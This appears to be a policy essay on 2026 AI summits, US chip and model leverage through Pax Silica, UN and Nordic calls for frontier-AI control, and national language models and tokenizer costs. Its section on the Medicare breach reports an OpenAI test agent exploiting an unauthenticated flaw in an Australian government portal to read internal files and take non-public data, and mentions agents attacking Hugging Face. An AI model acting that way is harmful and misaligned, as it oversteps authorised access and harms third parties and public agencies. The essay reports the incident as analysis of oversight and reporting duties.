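Some of the smaller deals were more definite because they had a named customer or partner. OpenAI agreed to be the first customer of a data-centre business owned by Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), an Indian IT company. The American chip company AMD agreed with TCS to install up to 200 megawatts of AI capacity, and the engineering company Larsen & Toubro announced a venture with Nvidia. A government short of compute most needs chip and cloud agreements like these, though all of them tie Indian data centres to American suppliers.

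None of the amounts in the table is money spent since the summit. According to Kariappa (2026), in *AI Impact Summit*, Reliance plans to have 120 megawatts of data-centre capacity online in 2026. Outsiders can check whether it meets this early milestone. A site of that size usually takes more than ten months to plan and build, so Reliance had probably started work before it announced the plan. As the summit opened, the government also allocated $1.1 billion of its own money to a fund for start-ups in AI and other advanced technology.

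### South Korea, the UAE and Saudi Arabia

South Korea had different reasons to host in 2024. Two of its companies, Samsung and SK Hynix, make much of the memory that AI chips need, so it already had a place in the industry and less need than India to use a summit to attract data centres. Hosting gave it a chance to be seen as a country that helps write the rules. Samsung and the internet company Naver joined OpenAI and Google in signing voluntary safety commitments in Seoul. The summit also added innovation to the agenda, which suited a country that sells AI hardware.

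Investment also seems to have been a secondary aim at the Seoul summit, because the leaders met online, where ministers and chief executives have little opportunity to make private deals. South Korea may still have hoped that a reputation for responsible AI would help its exporters, but a desire for status and influence explains its conduct better than a search for capital.

The UAE, which will host a summit in 2028, has plenty of capital but needs advanced chips, partners and permission to invest abroad. It has mostly pursued these in talks with the US. In January 2026, it joined Pax Silica, an American-led coalition on AI supply chains. Its minister of state, Saeed Al Hajeri, expected membership to bring faster approval for Emirati investments in the US, access to technology that many countries lack, and "seats on the table", according to The National's *UAE joins US-led Pax Silica to boost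 AI goals* (2026). He also expected to announce an AI investment deal with South Korea soon.

The UAE's delegation to a Pax Silica meeting in Washington that June included the technology companies G42 and Core42 and the investment company MGX (Middle East AI News, *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement*, 2026). This suggests that the government mainly wanted business from the meeting. It could do that business without hosting an AI summit, so its offer to host one in 2028 probably has more to do with standing. Hosting would let the UAE set the agenda for countries that buy AI as well as those that sell it, and present itself as more than a rich customer.

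Saudi Arabia has similar assets but is further from the American coalition. Jacob Helberg, the US official in charge of Pax Silica, said in January that talks on Saudi membership were at an early stage, and the country was not among the members named in June. The AI summits let the Saudi government show its Arabic language model and training programmes to possible partners without choosing a side.

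### Dependence on American technology

The US and China control roughly 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure, according to Nolan. Most governments at the summits therefore run their AI on equipment or services that a foreign government can restrict. American companies need export licences to sell advanced chips to many countries, so US officials have a direct say in who gets them.

In June 2026 the US government showed that it could cut off access to AI models as well as chips. The Department of Commerce forced Anthropic to disable two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for "any foreign national", according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic’s model shutdown just handed India’s sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* concluded that any country relying on American AI was "one policy decision away from disruption".

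*India Hopeful on Continued AI Access After US Assurance* (Patel, 2026) reports that Indian officials raised the danger of sudden restrictions in talks with the US later that month. Krishnan said afterwards that the Americans had promised not to cut off access once they had provided it, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Assures India AI Access Won't Be Cut Off*. This assurance, which one side described to journalists, is useful but much weaker than a contract, and it doesn't cover models the US has not yet released to India.

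#### Pax Silica

The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, minerals and energy for AI and to reduce dependence on China. Its founding declaration is not legally binding. These are the members outside the US, the UK and the EU:

| Joined | Governments |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea |
| January 2026 | Qatar, UAE |
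| February 2026 | India |
| April and May 2026 | Norway, Philippines |
| June 2026 | Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Panama, Paraguay |

Brazil, Kenya, Barbados and Saudi Arabia are not on the list. Totals for June vary because some governments signed only after the first announcement. Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) reported 22 signatories, while The National counted 24 member countries. A separate joint statement on AI from the same meeting had 35 signatories. Middle East AI News counted all 35 as coalition members, but Bahrain, for example, signed the statement and is not a member.

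In November, a smaller group went further and signed a declaration in San Francisco on protecting sensitive technology and critical infrastructure. Tulsa Today published the declaration in *Secure Foundations* (2026). The signatories were the US, the UK, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the UAE. None of the Latin American members signed it.

The Indian government, which had not been among the founders of Pax Silica, wanted membership partly for status. When the invitation came in January, Krishnan described it as recognition of India as a trusted partner, according to Lokmat Times' *India's inclusion in Pax Silica reflects strategic trust* (2026). India joined on the fifth day of its own summit (Digital India, *India Joins Pax Silica at India AI Impact Summit 2026*, 2026), which gave both governments a large audience. Joining fitted awkwardly with Krishnan's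 earlier warning that countries should not become too dependent on any one part of the world.

The coalition's material benefits are still uncertain, so for now governments are joining mostly for what they expect to get later. Bean broadly supports the coalition in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* but found few tangible results by mid-2026. He also described a proposed fund that would combine money from Japan's SoftBank, Singapore's Temasek and the UAE's Mubadala, so some members would supply capital.

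#### The American AI Exports Program

The American programme for exporting AI systems is open to groups of companies but not to governments. Each group applies with a package of hardware, data, models, cybersecurity and applications. Accepted groups can get federal loans, government investment and faster licences (Axios, *How Trump's planned AI exports program works*, 2025). American officials then present the packages to foreign buyers (International Trade Administration, *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia*). The first round brought in 78 applications (International Trade Administration, *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps*, 2026).

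Such a package could appeal to a country without much compute, since a ministry might get in one purchase what it would otherwise have to assemble from several suppliers. The American government wants not only sales but also worldwide adoption of American "technologies, standards, and governance models", which CyberScoop reported is an aim of the executive order behind the programme.

### How dependence affects what governments say

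A government that hopes for chips has reason not to antagonise the country that licenses them. In New Delhi, Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, rejected centralised oversight of AI and urged countries to build their own systems on American technology. He said that full self-sufficiency was unrealistic for any country and that "America wants to help." A minister who responded by calling for binding international rules would have publicly opposed a possible supplier.

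In June's *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the signatories supported a "pro-growth regulatory environment" and said they intended to widen access to compute. The statement does not make access conditional on light regulation. But Helberg told the same meeting that governments should not approach AI primarily through restriction, so delegations hoping for compute could infer that he would prefer speeches that did not focus on restriction.

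India's own preferences are enough to explain the wording of the New Delhi declaration. Its government had published guidelines in November 2025 that relied on existing laws and voluntary compliance, and Krishnan had described the move away from safety before the Pax Silica coalition existed. American pressure may have made the government more comfortable with a position it already held. India was about to join the coalition, and the declaration contained no demand that the US would have found hard to accept. It is unclear from the dates whether pressure affected the text, because the invitation to join came in January and a nearly final draft was circulating by 10 February.

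The pressure also has limits. Indian officials complained about the risk of losing access while guests at an American event. The San Francisco declaration uses the Trump administration's preferred term, "super intelligence", but a footnote explains that for some participants this means artificial intelligence. The footnote is a small point, but at least one government cared enough to have it included.

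I would expect dependence to have most effect on what governments leave out of their speeches, which is hard to observe. 

### Would the investment have come anyway?

Most of the investment in India would probably have come without the summit. Google, Microsoft and Amazon had made their large pledges before it, and they had good commercial reasons. India has the second-largest number of ChatGPT users in the world and is Anthropic's second-largest market. Krishnan said India's large grid, with plenty of solar and wind power, makes it easier to supply data centres there than in many other countries.

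Reliance and Adani are Indian companies investing at home, so they didn't need an international summit to learn about the market. Reliance's chairman, Mukesh Ambani, said the cost of compute was the main obstacle to wider use of AI, which was true regardless of the summit. A public promise in front of the prime minister may bring a company some goodwill, which would explain why both conglomerates waited for the summit or chose large round numbers for it.

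The split between earlier and later pledges is an imperfect test of the summit's effect, because the government was already preparing the summit when Google and Microsoft made their announcements. The approaching event may have led them to announce sooner, since chief executives don't like to attend such gatherings with nothing to offer. The summit most likely changed the timing and publicity of the big investments and may have caused some of the smaller partnerships. Its effect was probably a small fraction of $250 billion, though even 1% would be $2.5 billion, twice the budget of the IndiaAI Mission.

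The UAE, by comparison, joined Pax Silica two years before its turn to host. Large or rich countries also have other ways to meet AI companies. Brookings, a Washington research institute, notes that AI executives joined leaders for a working lunch at the G7 summit in France in June 2026, and that a new commission linked to the AI for Good meeting pairs chief executives with heads of state. A small country might gain more from a summit because its ministers have fewer other chances to meet executives, but it also has a smaller market to offer them. Barbados has no prospect of attracting investment on the Indian scale, though a single useful meeting could justify the air fare.

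### Safety policy after the summits

India's position on safety changed little after the summit. In June 2026 Krishnan still said that AI needed innovation and that it was too early to regulate it. In New Delhi, frontier companies had promised the Indian government that they would publish data on how people use their systems, in addition to their voluntary commitment on under-represented languages. The computer scientist Stuart Russell thought it was a good sign that there were any commitments. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, complained that participants had informally discussed issues from child safety to loss of control, but that the official outcome did not include them.

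South Korea did more. In November 2024 it opened the AI safety institute it had promised in Seoul, and the following month its parliament passed a general law on AI. The country then joined Pax Silica and still brought the law into force in January 2026, so a government can accept American language on growth in international settings and still regulate AI at home.

Two cases, South Korea and India, can't show that investment makes governments less interested in safety, especially since they differ in other ways. South Korea is richer, hosted its summit while the Biden administration was promoting safety institutes, and was planning its own AI legislation. India hosted after the American position had changed. Neither government seems to have given up a safety policy in return for investment. The Indian government had already decided against strict rules, and the South Korean government kept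 the ones it had.

More subtly, "security" can take the place of "safety". Helberg said the US views danger "through the prism of threats to our critical infrastructure and cyber security". The San Francisco declaration likewise deals with theft, hostile control and damage to supply chains, and provides for a working group on security and resilience. Such work could protect India or the UAE from some serious attacks, but it would do much less about a model that behaves dangerously when run by its lawful owner, which was one of the main concerns at Bletchley Park.

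## Protection from AI risks that begin abroad

An AI system can harm people far from where its developer works. In June 2026 an AI system that the American company OpenAI was testing broke into an Australian government server. Australia had no say over the test and did not hear about the break-in for almost three months. Governments that buy AI from abroad have good reason to want rules to prevent this, even when they also want the same companies to build data centres at home.

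### Why a country without a developer may want strict rules

Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, said that companies may develop models in only a couple of places but "the risk can travel anywhere" (Global Issues, *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond*, 2026). Criminals in one country can use a model from a second country to attack a bank in a third. A hospital can buy a foreign system that fails on local patients. A developer can also lose control of a system during a test, as OpenAI did.

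The government of the affected country usually has no authority to inspect the developer's laboratory or order a test before release. It can set conditions for selling AI in its own market, but this gives it much influence only if the market is large. An AI company would be more reluctant to lose access to India than to Barbados, which has fewer than 300,000 people. Rules that the US government enforced on its own companies, or that many countries adopted together, would protect Barbados much better than any law it could pass alone. Foreign companies would also bear most of the cost of complying, though their customers might face higher prices or later releases.

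Poorer countries are also less able to limit the damage after an attack. Specialist incident response teams contain computer attacks and repair the systems. High-income countries have 500 of these teams and low-income countries have six, according to the World Bank's World Development Report 2026, which Gill cited. Part of the gap exists because the World Bank's high-income group has about three times as many countries, but that group still has more than twenty times as many teams per country. The count does not measure the teams' size or skill.

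A large cyberattack can seriously damage a small economy. Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan (2025), in *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries*, give the example of Costa Rica, where criminals attacked more than 20 government agencies with ransomware in 2022. The government declared a national emergency, and the losses came to about 2.4% of annual GDP. The attackers did not have today's AI, so the example does not show how much AI adds to the danger.

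Wiaterek and colleagues also argue that safety helps poorer countries to adopt technology, because people use services they trust. They point to M-PESA, the Kenyan mobile-money service, whose security and institutional backing reassured its users. The comparison only partly holds, because Kenyan authorities could supervise M-PESA but have no such power over a laboratory in California. Their more basic point, that states with fewer resources find it harder to absorb a shock, doesn't depend on this comparison. Two of the three authors work for organisations that promote AI safety or security.

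### The Medicare breach

The Australian case is unusually well documented because the government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* puts them in order.

Early on 19 June, Australian time (18 June in the US), an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. An agent is an AI system that works through a task on its own, for example by searching websites and running code. This agent was an internal model without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public products. It tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare and failed. It then turned to a portal run by Services Australia, a government agency, for statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme.

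The agent found that the portal's server would carry out instructions sent through its public reporting page without requiring a password. It used this to read parts of the internal program files and settings, list files, and create a small test file and read it back. It also retrieved non-public statistics. OpenAI later told the agency that it had found no evidence that the model had seen patient records or passwords, deleted anything or kept its access.

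| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach after reviewing past agent runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia address meant for tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff find the email in a daily check |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness, informs the Australian Signals Directorate (an intelligence agency) and takes the portal offline |
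| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI safety institute learn of the breach |

OpenAI was responsible for most of the delay. It took nearly eight weeks to notice the breach and another 29 days to report it. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in early September, about a week before the email. The Australian government then took five days to close the portal and nine to tell the prime minister's office, partly because its staff had rated the impact as low.

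Australia might never have found out about the breach by itself, as Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, accepted at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. OpenAI found the breach while reviewing its records after a different incident in July, when its agents attacked Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models. Australia therefore depended on a foreign company deciding to search its records and report what it found.

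#### What Australia could do

The Australian government could repair its own server and ask OpenAI for an explanation. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained to Altman in person. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reported that the parliamentary inquiry got an apology, although Altman declined to appear and sent Kwon.

Punishing anyone was much harder. The Australian Federal Police said that nobody had formally reported a crime and that it had not opened an investigation. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* states that the agent had broken no current law. Albanese did not answer directly when journalists asked whether OpenAI had avoided charges for that reason.

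Later in the year the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the government plans a regulator that could impose large penalties on companies that refuse independent checks of their models or don't quickly report cybersecurity incidents. It will also consider making it a crime for developers to fail to take reasonable steps to stop a model from doing harm. The bill will not reach parliament until 2027.

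A duty to report would have addressed the 29 days in which OpenAI knew and Australia didn't, but not the eight weeks before that, because a company can't report what it hasn't noticed. Detecting a problem sooner requires monitoring the agents while they run. Kwon said OpenAI now monitors its models in real time during tests, and that this let it warn the state of New South Wales about a later hack within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. A foreign government can demand such monitoring but would struggle to check that it is happening.

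Australia was also better prepared than most countries. Services Australia had penetration testers (staff who attack its systems to find weaknesses), a 24-hour security centre and an intelligence agency it could call. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents with its agents. If one of them is a ministry with a single IT officer, that officer may have to assess the email, find the weakness and take the service offline without help.

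### What governments asked for at the UN

News of the breach came out during the UN General Assembly's annual leaders' speeches, and Albanese used his on 24 September to call for standards. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects statements by eleven other governments. The table groups these governments by their main demand, though several made more than one.

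| Main demand | Government | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Türkiye | A UN convention on AI, which President Erdoğan called long overdue |
| Rules | Barbados | Rules that every state has had a chance to shape |
| Rules | South Africa | An African stake in making the rules, linked to the continent's minerals |
| Rules | Japan | Use of the Hiroshima AI Process, existing principles and a code of conduct that Japan helped to launch |
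| Access | South Korea | A "Global AI Hub", so that no country misses the basic benefits |
| Access | Bangladesh | Technology transfer, skills and affordable technology |
| Capacity | DR Congo | A fund to build capacity; AI infrastructure linked to cobalt and other minerals |
| Slower pace | Pakistan | Serious attention to calls for a slower pace, with conditions |
| National freedom | India | Each nation's right to its own models and strategy |
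| Less restriction | Nigeria | No surrender of its technological future to "paranoia" |
| Less restriction | Argentina | No regulation in advance, and limited liability for companies that use AI agents |

Only Pakistan took up the idea of slowing frontier AI, and its foreign minister, Mohammad Ishaq Dar, added that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". He worried that a few countries or companies would use safety as a reason to keep the technology to themselves. The same fear also keeps some governments away from safety talks. Most of the other countries in the selection wanted a say in the rules or a larger share of the benefits. Jahangir and Hendrix chose the statements, so the selection doesn't show how common each demand was among the UN's 193 members.

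Access to foreign technology can help a government protect itself from foreign AI risks. DR Congo's foreign minister, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, told the Security Council that developing countries should not just receive standards they had too little part in writing, according to Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026). A government that has never run an advanced model will find it hard to write a standard for one, so DR Congo's request for capacity is partly a request for the means to protect itself.

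Nigeria endorsed the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, which warned of catastrophic harm from AI. In its 2026 speech, Nigeria acknowledged that people could use AI to wage war but emphasised the benefits for healthcare, education and farming. Its government has urgent needs in all three areas, and can see those benefits more easily than a risk that has not yet caused it an obvious loss.

#### How many leaders mentioned AI

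UN officials said that 135 leaders had raised concerns about AI during the week, compared with three in 2017. In an interview with the journalist Mark Leon Goldberg, however, Gill said that 135 countries had mentioned AI, "including its risks", in their General Assembly speeches, up from close to 50 in 2025. He did not explain who had counted or what qualified as a mention. Bangladesh's foreign minister, Khalilur Rahman, gave a total of 128, compared with five delegations four years earlier.

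Differences in counting can't explain a rise this large. But not every government that mentioned AI was worried about it. Argentina and Nigeria both argued against too much caution, and a count of mentions would include them along with Türkiye and Barbados. About 130 governments mentioned AI in their most prominent speech of the year, but how many of them wanted stricter rules is unknown.

### Two calls for control of frontier AI

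On 21 September, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway published an appeal that responded directly to the year's incidents. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) refers to systems that had recently got around testing safeguards and exploited vulnerabilities. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) describes its demands:

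- Companies should publish clear safety procedures, test models before deployment and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks.
- Governments should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that countries in every region can get trusted help with evaluation.
- UN member states should explore an institution that could set standards, make verification possible and call governments together when AI passes agreed levels of capability.

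The last of these revives the Seoul summit's idea of risk thresholds, though the call does not define them. Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites, according to News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). Such a body would give Kenya or Singapore some assurance about laboratories their own officials can't enter. It would also need the consent of the US and China, neither of which had signed.

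#### Who signed

The call opened with 22 leaders from 20 countries, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). Both the president and the prime minister of Finland signed, as did Ursula von der Leyen for the European Commission, which explains why some newspapers reported 22 countries. At least eleven of the 20 countries were outside the US, the UK and the EU:

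| Region | First signatories |
|---|---|
| Europe | Iceland, Norway |
| Middle East and Central Asia | Bahrain, Kazakhstan, Türkiye, UAE |
| Africa | Kenya, South Africa |
| Asia and Oceania | Australia, Singapore |
| North America | Canada |

El Balad's *في أروقة الأمم المتحدة.. إطلاق دعوة دولية للرقابة على نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي* is the source for the information on Bahrain. By 20 November the total had risen to 32 states and the Commission.

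Australia, Kazakhstan, Norway, Singapore and the UAE had all joined the American-led Pax Silica coalition before they signed. They backed a safety appeal without the US even though they depend on American chips. The organisers had made this easier by deciding not to ask for a pause or a slowdown, as InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026) reported. Stubb also left the form of the institution open to avoid putting off governments that distrust the UN.

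The Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch thought the appeal was too timid. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, said that a worldwide agreement would take years, while the EU and the US could hold the leading companies to account immediately by enforcing existing laws, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. He is probably right about the speed, but relying on EU and US enforcement would leave the decision with Brussels and Washington, and a Kenyan minister could not make either of them act.

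#### The call from Macron's meeting

President Emmanuel Macron of France, who had not signed the Nordic appeal at its launch, issued another appeal, the Paris Call for AI Security, at a summit he hosted. Unlike the Nordic appeal, it has AI developers among its signatories. UN News counted 17 states and 10 developers on 20 November. Three days later Macron gave totals of 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. Neither account named the signatories, so the totals don't show how many governments from outside Europe took part.

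Macron said that companies should have to accept the call's principles, which are currently voluntary, before they get access to markets. A bloc as large as the EU could use this condition to get companies to change their practices. A small country could then benefit from copying the condition, because companies would already have made the changes for the larger market.

### The Bridgetown summit

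Barbados and the UN held the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety on 23 November 2026. It was separate from the summit series.

#### Why Barbados

Gill told Goldberg that the most exposed countries should help shape decisions about AI instead of adapting to choices made elsewhere, and that Barbados had consistently argued this about other global problems. Its prime minister, Mia Mottley, had become well known for making that case on climate change. The comparison suits Barbados, which has had almost no part in causing either problem but could suffer from both.

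Barbados was also a practical location because the UN's scientific panel on AI was holding its second in-person meeting there, so many of the experts would already be present. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, was to leave office at the end of December and had little time left to start a new initiative. Barbados became co-host of an AI summit without competing with richer countries, and Mottley could put her own questions on the agenda.

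#### Who came

The organisers had expected about 150 participants, some of them online. *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架* (谭, 2026) reports that more than 250 took part, from governments, companies, AI safety institutes, universities and campaign groups. Before the meeting, UN officials said they expected ministers from Norway and Finland, a senior American diplomat and Chinese experts. Macron and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, sent video messages.

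The UAE sent a minister of state, Noura Al Kaabi, to the Bridgetown summit. She spoke about languages and heritage and presented the UAE's Falcon models, including one for the Emirati dialect, according to *Noura Al Kaabi participates in Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety* (2026) by the state news agency, WAM. The UAE had signed the Nordic call for mandatory testing two months earlier, but WAM's account of her contribution is mostly about the country's achievements in AI.

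#### The proposed framework

The participants discussed risk management at one round table and access, inclusion and languages at the other. The organisers left out military uses of AI. They had planned no negotiated text, so the results came from the hosts rather than from a vote or a list of endorsements.

Guterres asked UN member states to agree on a Multilateral AI Risk Management Framework within a year. Noroeste's *Guterres advierte que la IA traerá un cambio histórico de poder* lists its six parts: shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, clear standards, basic transparency, independent evaluation of advanced models, and help for each country to put these into practice.

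Gill said countries would use the framework, which would be neither a treaty nor regulation, to build their own systems with the same terms and comparable tests. They would also tell each other about serious incidents and near misses. Governments might deal with the remaining risks through insurance or by preparing for failures. If the United States had belonged to such an arrangement in 2026, Australia might have heard about the Medicare breach in August. But under a voluntary framework, OpenAI and the American government would still have decided whether to tell Australia.

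Mottley wanted firmer protection. An interviewer asked her whether an AI company should pay if its agent hacked a bank in Barbados, and whether her government should have an off switch for the company's models. She said yes to both, and added that buyers should insist on the switch as a condition of purchase. An off switch would help if a system that Barbados had bought began to malfunction, but it would not have stopped the agent in the Medicare case, which OpenAI was running for itself. Liability would give companies a reason to prevent both kinds of accident. To collect compensation, though, Barbados would need a court whose judgments the company had to obey.

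#### What the summit pledged

The hosts issued the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity. It urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in the Global South's AI capacity, as Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported. Participants also proposed that countries in a region share a pool of graphics processors, the chips that run most AI. Mottley said participants had urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control.

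Shared chips would serve both safety and development. Mottley argued that a country must be able to understand and supervise AI systems to protect its people, and testing a large model takes a lot of compute. Barbados could not justify buying enough for occasional tests, but a group of Caribbean countries sharing the chips might.

None of this came with funding. Guterres had proposed a Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building with a target of about $3 billion in initial pledges, but the closing text named no donors, according to Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“*. That target, meant to cover the whole developing world, is a little over twice the budget of the IndiaAI Mission. The article also found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing. The next opportunities to develop the framework are a UN dialogue in New York in May 2027, the Geneva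 summit in June and a G20 summit in Manchester in December.

### Did the incidents of 2026 change policy?

Australia is the best test case because its policy before the breach is well known. In late 2025 its government published a national AI plan that relied on existing law and dropped earlier proposals for mandatory guardrails on high-risk systems. The Otago Daily Times' *Australia full speed ahead on AI train* linked that decision to the plan's main aim of attracting data centres. The government gave its new AI safety institute A$30 million but no legal powers, according to IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan*. A year later the government was planning a regulator, large fines and possibly a new criminal offence.

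The Medicare breach can't have caused that reversal. When Albanese announced in July that he would put national AI standards into law, the agent had already broken in, but nobody in the government knew. Albanese later said he made the decision because AI companies needed the public's consent. An August survey by JWS Research, taken before the breach became public, found that 44% of Australians saw AI as a risk and 17% as an opportunity. The attack on Hugging Face, which also became public in July, may have added to the pressure.

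The breach also does not fully explain why Albanese signed the Nordic call. His office learned of it on 19 September, two days before the launch, and governments rarely decide to join an international appeal that quickly. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* (2026) reports that the government used the breach to strengthen its case for joining, which suggests it already had a case before the breach.

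The breach seems to have affected the details more. The rapid review happened only because of it, and the plans for quick reporting and a "failure to prevent" offence respond to what went wrong between June and September. These are still plans, and the companies have months to lobby before parliament sees a bill. The government still wants AI companies to train models in Australia, partly because it believes this would give it more influence over them.

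Elsewhere, the change has been mostly in what governments say. Twelve more states joined the Nordic call in two months, while President Trump was dismissing concerns about AI risks as a "hoax", so signing carried some political risk. But the call doesn't oblige them to require testing in their own law, and no government had publicly put money into Guterres's fund by the end of the Bridgetown summit. Most parliaments can't pass a law in two or three months, though governments can promise money in that time.

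OpenAI changed faster than any government, with real-time monitoring and a 48-hour warning to New South Wales. It did so after public embarrassment in Australia, a rich country whose parliament could question the company's executives with the international press watching. OpenAI could help others judge the effect of such incidents by listing the countries where it has notified organisations. If direct experience drives policy, governments on that list can be expected to draft laws sooner than their neighbours.

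## National and regional language models

A government that worries about foreign AI can ask for rules on the companies that build it, or it can pay for its own model. Singapore, Chile, Nigeria, India, the UAE and South Korea have all put public money or computing power into language models while taking part in the summits. A government whose engineers are training a model can make more specific requests at the summits, such as for downloadable weights, chips, text in its own languages, and tests that cover those languages.

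### Why governments pay for their own models

The most obvious reason for governments to build their own language models is that foreign ones work badly in many languages. *Latam GPT se hace realidad* (El Español, 2026) reports estimates that Spanish makes up only about 4% of the data used to train such models and Portuguese about 2%, though both are among the most widely spoken languages in the world. Models do much worse in low-resource languages, which have little digital text for training or testing AI. *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026), a technical report from Singapore's national AI programme, reports that Nemotron 3 Super, a model by the American chip company Nvidia, scored 71 in Indonesian and 5 in Burmese on a test where zero means no better than guessing.

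Models also make cultural errors in languages they handle well. In *Leveraging Wikidata for Geographically Informed Sociocultural Bias Dataset Creation*, Karmim, Pino and colleagues (2026) turned Wikipedia articles into more than 23,000 multiple-choice questions about 20 Latin American countries, and made a similar set about Spain. When asked in Spanish, every model they tested scored between two and ten percentage points higher on the Spain questions than on the Latin American ones. They attribute this gap to the models' training data. But the two sets contain different questions, and the ones about Spain may be easier. I suspect this explains part of the gap, because PatagonIA, a model specialised in Chilean Spanish, also scored about five points higher on Spain.

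A national model would not fix every fault of this kind. *Web search in Latin America* (2026) compared four AI assistants with three search engines on about 1,900 recent events involving nine countries. The assistants generally drew on a narrower range of news sources and showed local users less news from their own country. The assistants' answers depend on which web pages they find, so a Chilean model with a foreign search tool could have the same problem.

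Control over data is another motive. A health ministry that uses a model on a foreign company's servers has to send patient records there, while a model on the ministry's own computers keeps the records at home. The fear of losing access to American models is also a reason to run a model locally. A government could address both worries without training its own model by downloading an open-weight one, meaning a model whose trained parameters anyone can obtain, run and adapt. The supplier could not switch off that copy. The ministry would still need chips and staff who can run the model, and it might not get the next version.

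The case for training a model therefore depends more on skills and industry. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) describes how talented researchers leave for countries with better pay and equipment, which weakens the places they leave. A national project gives some of them a reason to stay. Álvaro Soto, who directs CENIA, Chile's national AI centre, told reporters that relying completely on foreign developers was "a bit naive", according to La Tercera's *LatamGPT*. He described technological sovereignty as having enough local ability to take part in decisions, and said it did not require isolation. According to AP's *Chile launches open-source AI model designed for Latin America* (2026), his colleague Rodrigo Durán said that a country can't regulate something it doesn't understand.

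### Tokens and the cost of a language

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens, short pieces of text from a fixed list. To make the list, developers usually start with single characters or bytes, find the pair that occurs most often in a large sample of text, merge it into one token, and repeat until the list is full. English dominates most of these samples, as Churchill and Skiena explain in *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (2026). Common English words therefore tend to get their own tokens, while words in other scripts break into fragments.

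OpenAI's *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024) shows the effect with a short greeting. With OpenAI's older tokenizer, the greeting took 27 tokens in English and 145, more than five times as many, in Gujarati, an Indian language with tens of millions of speakers. A new tokenizer with a longer list of tokens cut the counts to 24 in English and 33 in Gujarati.

OpenAI was advertising its own product, but Churchill and Skiena found a similar improvement using 997 sentences that people had translated from English. They divided each translation's token count by that of the English original and averaged the results. The table gives this ratio for three tokenizers. The last column shows how much English-equivalent text fits in GPT-4o's context window (the most text it can take in at once), calculated by dividing the window's 128,000 tokens by the GPT-4o ratio.

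| Language | GPT-4 | Llama 3 | GPT-4o | Effective context with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 128,000 |
| Vietnamese | 2.47 | 1.40 | 1.50 | 85,300 |
| Hindi | 4.83 | 2.56 | 1.59 | 80,500 |
| Bengali | 5.89 | 5.85 | 1.72 | 74,400 |
| Telugu | 8.44 | 8.44 | 1.96 | 65,300 |
| Shan (Myanmar) | 15.33 | 15.13 | 8.10 | 15,800 |

Companies usually charge by the token, so the ratio is also roughly the relative price. For Amharic, the most widely used language of government in Ethiopia, the GPT-4o ratio is 5.91. An Ethiopian clinic working in Amharic would pay about six times as much as an English-speaking one to process the same text, and wait about six times as long for an equivalent answer. The context window would hold only as much content as about 21,700 tokens of English, so a long document or conversation would exceed it much sooner.

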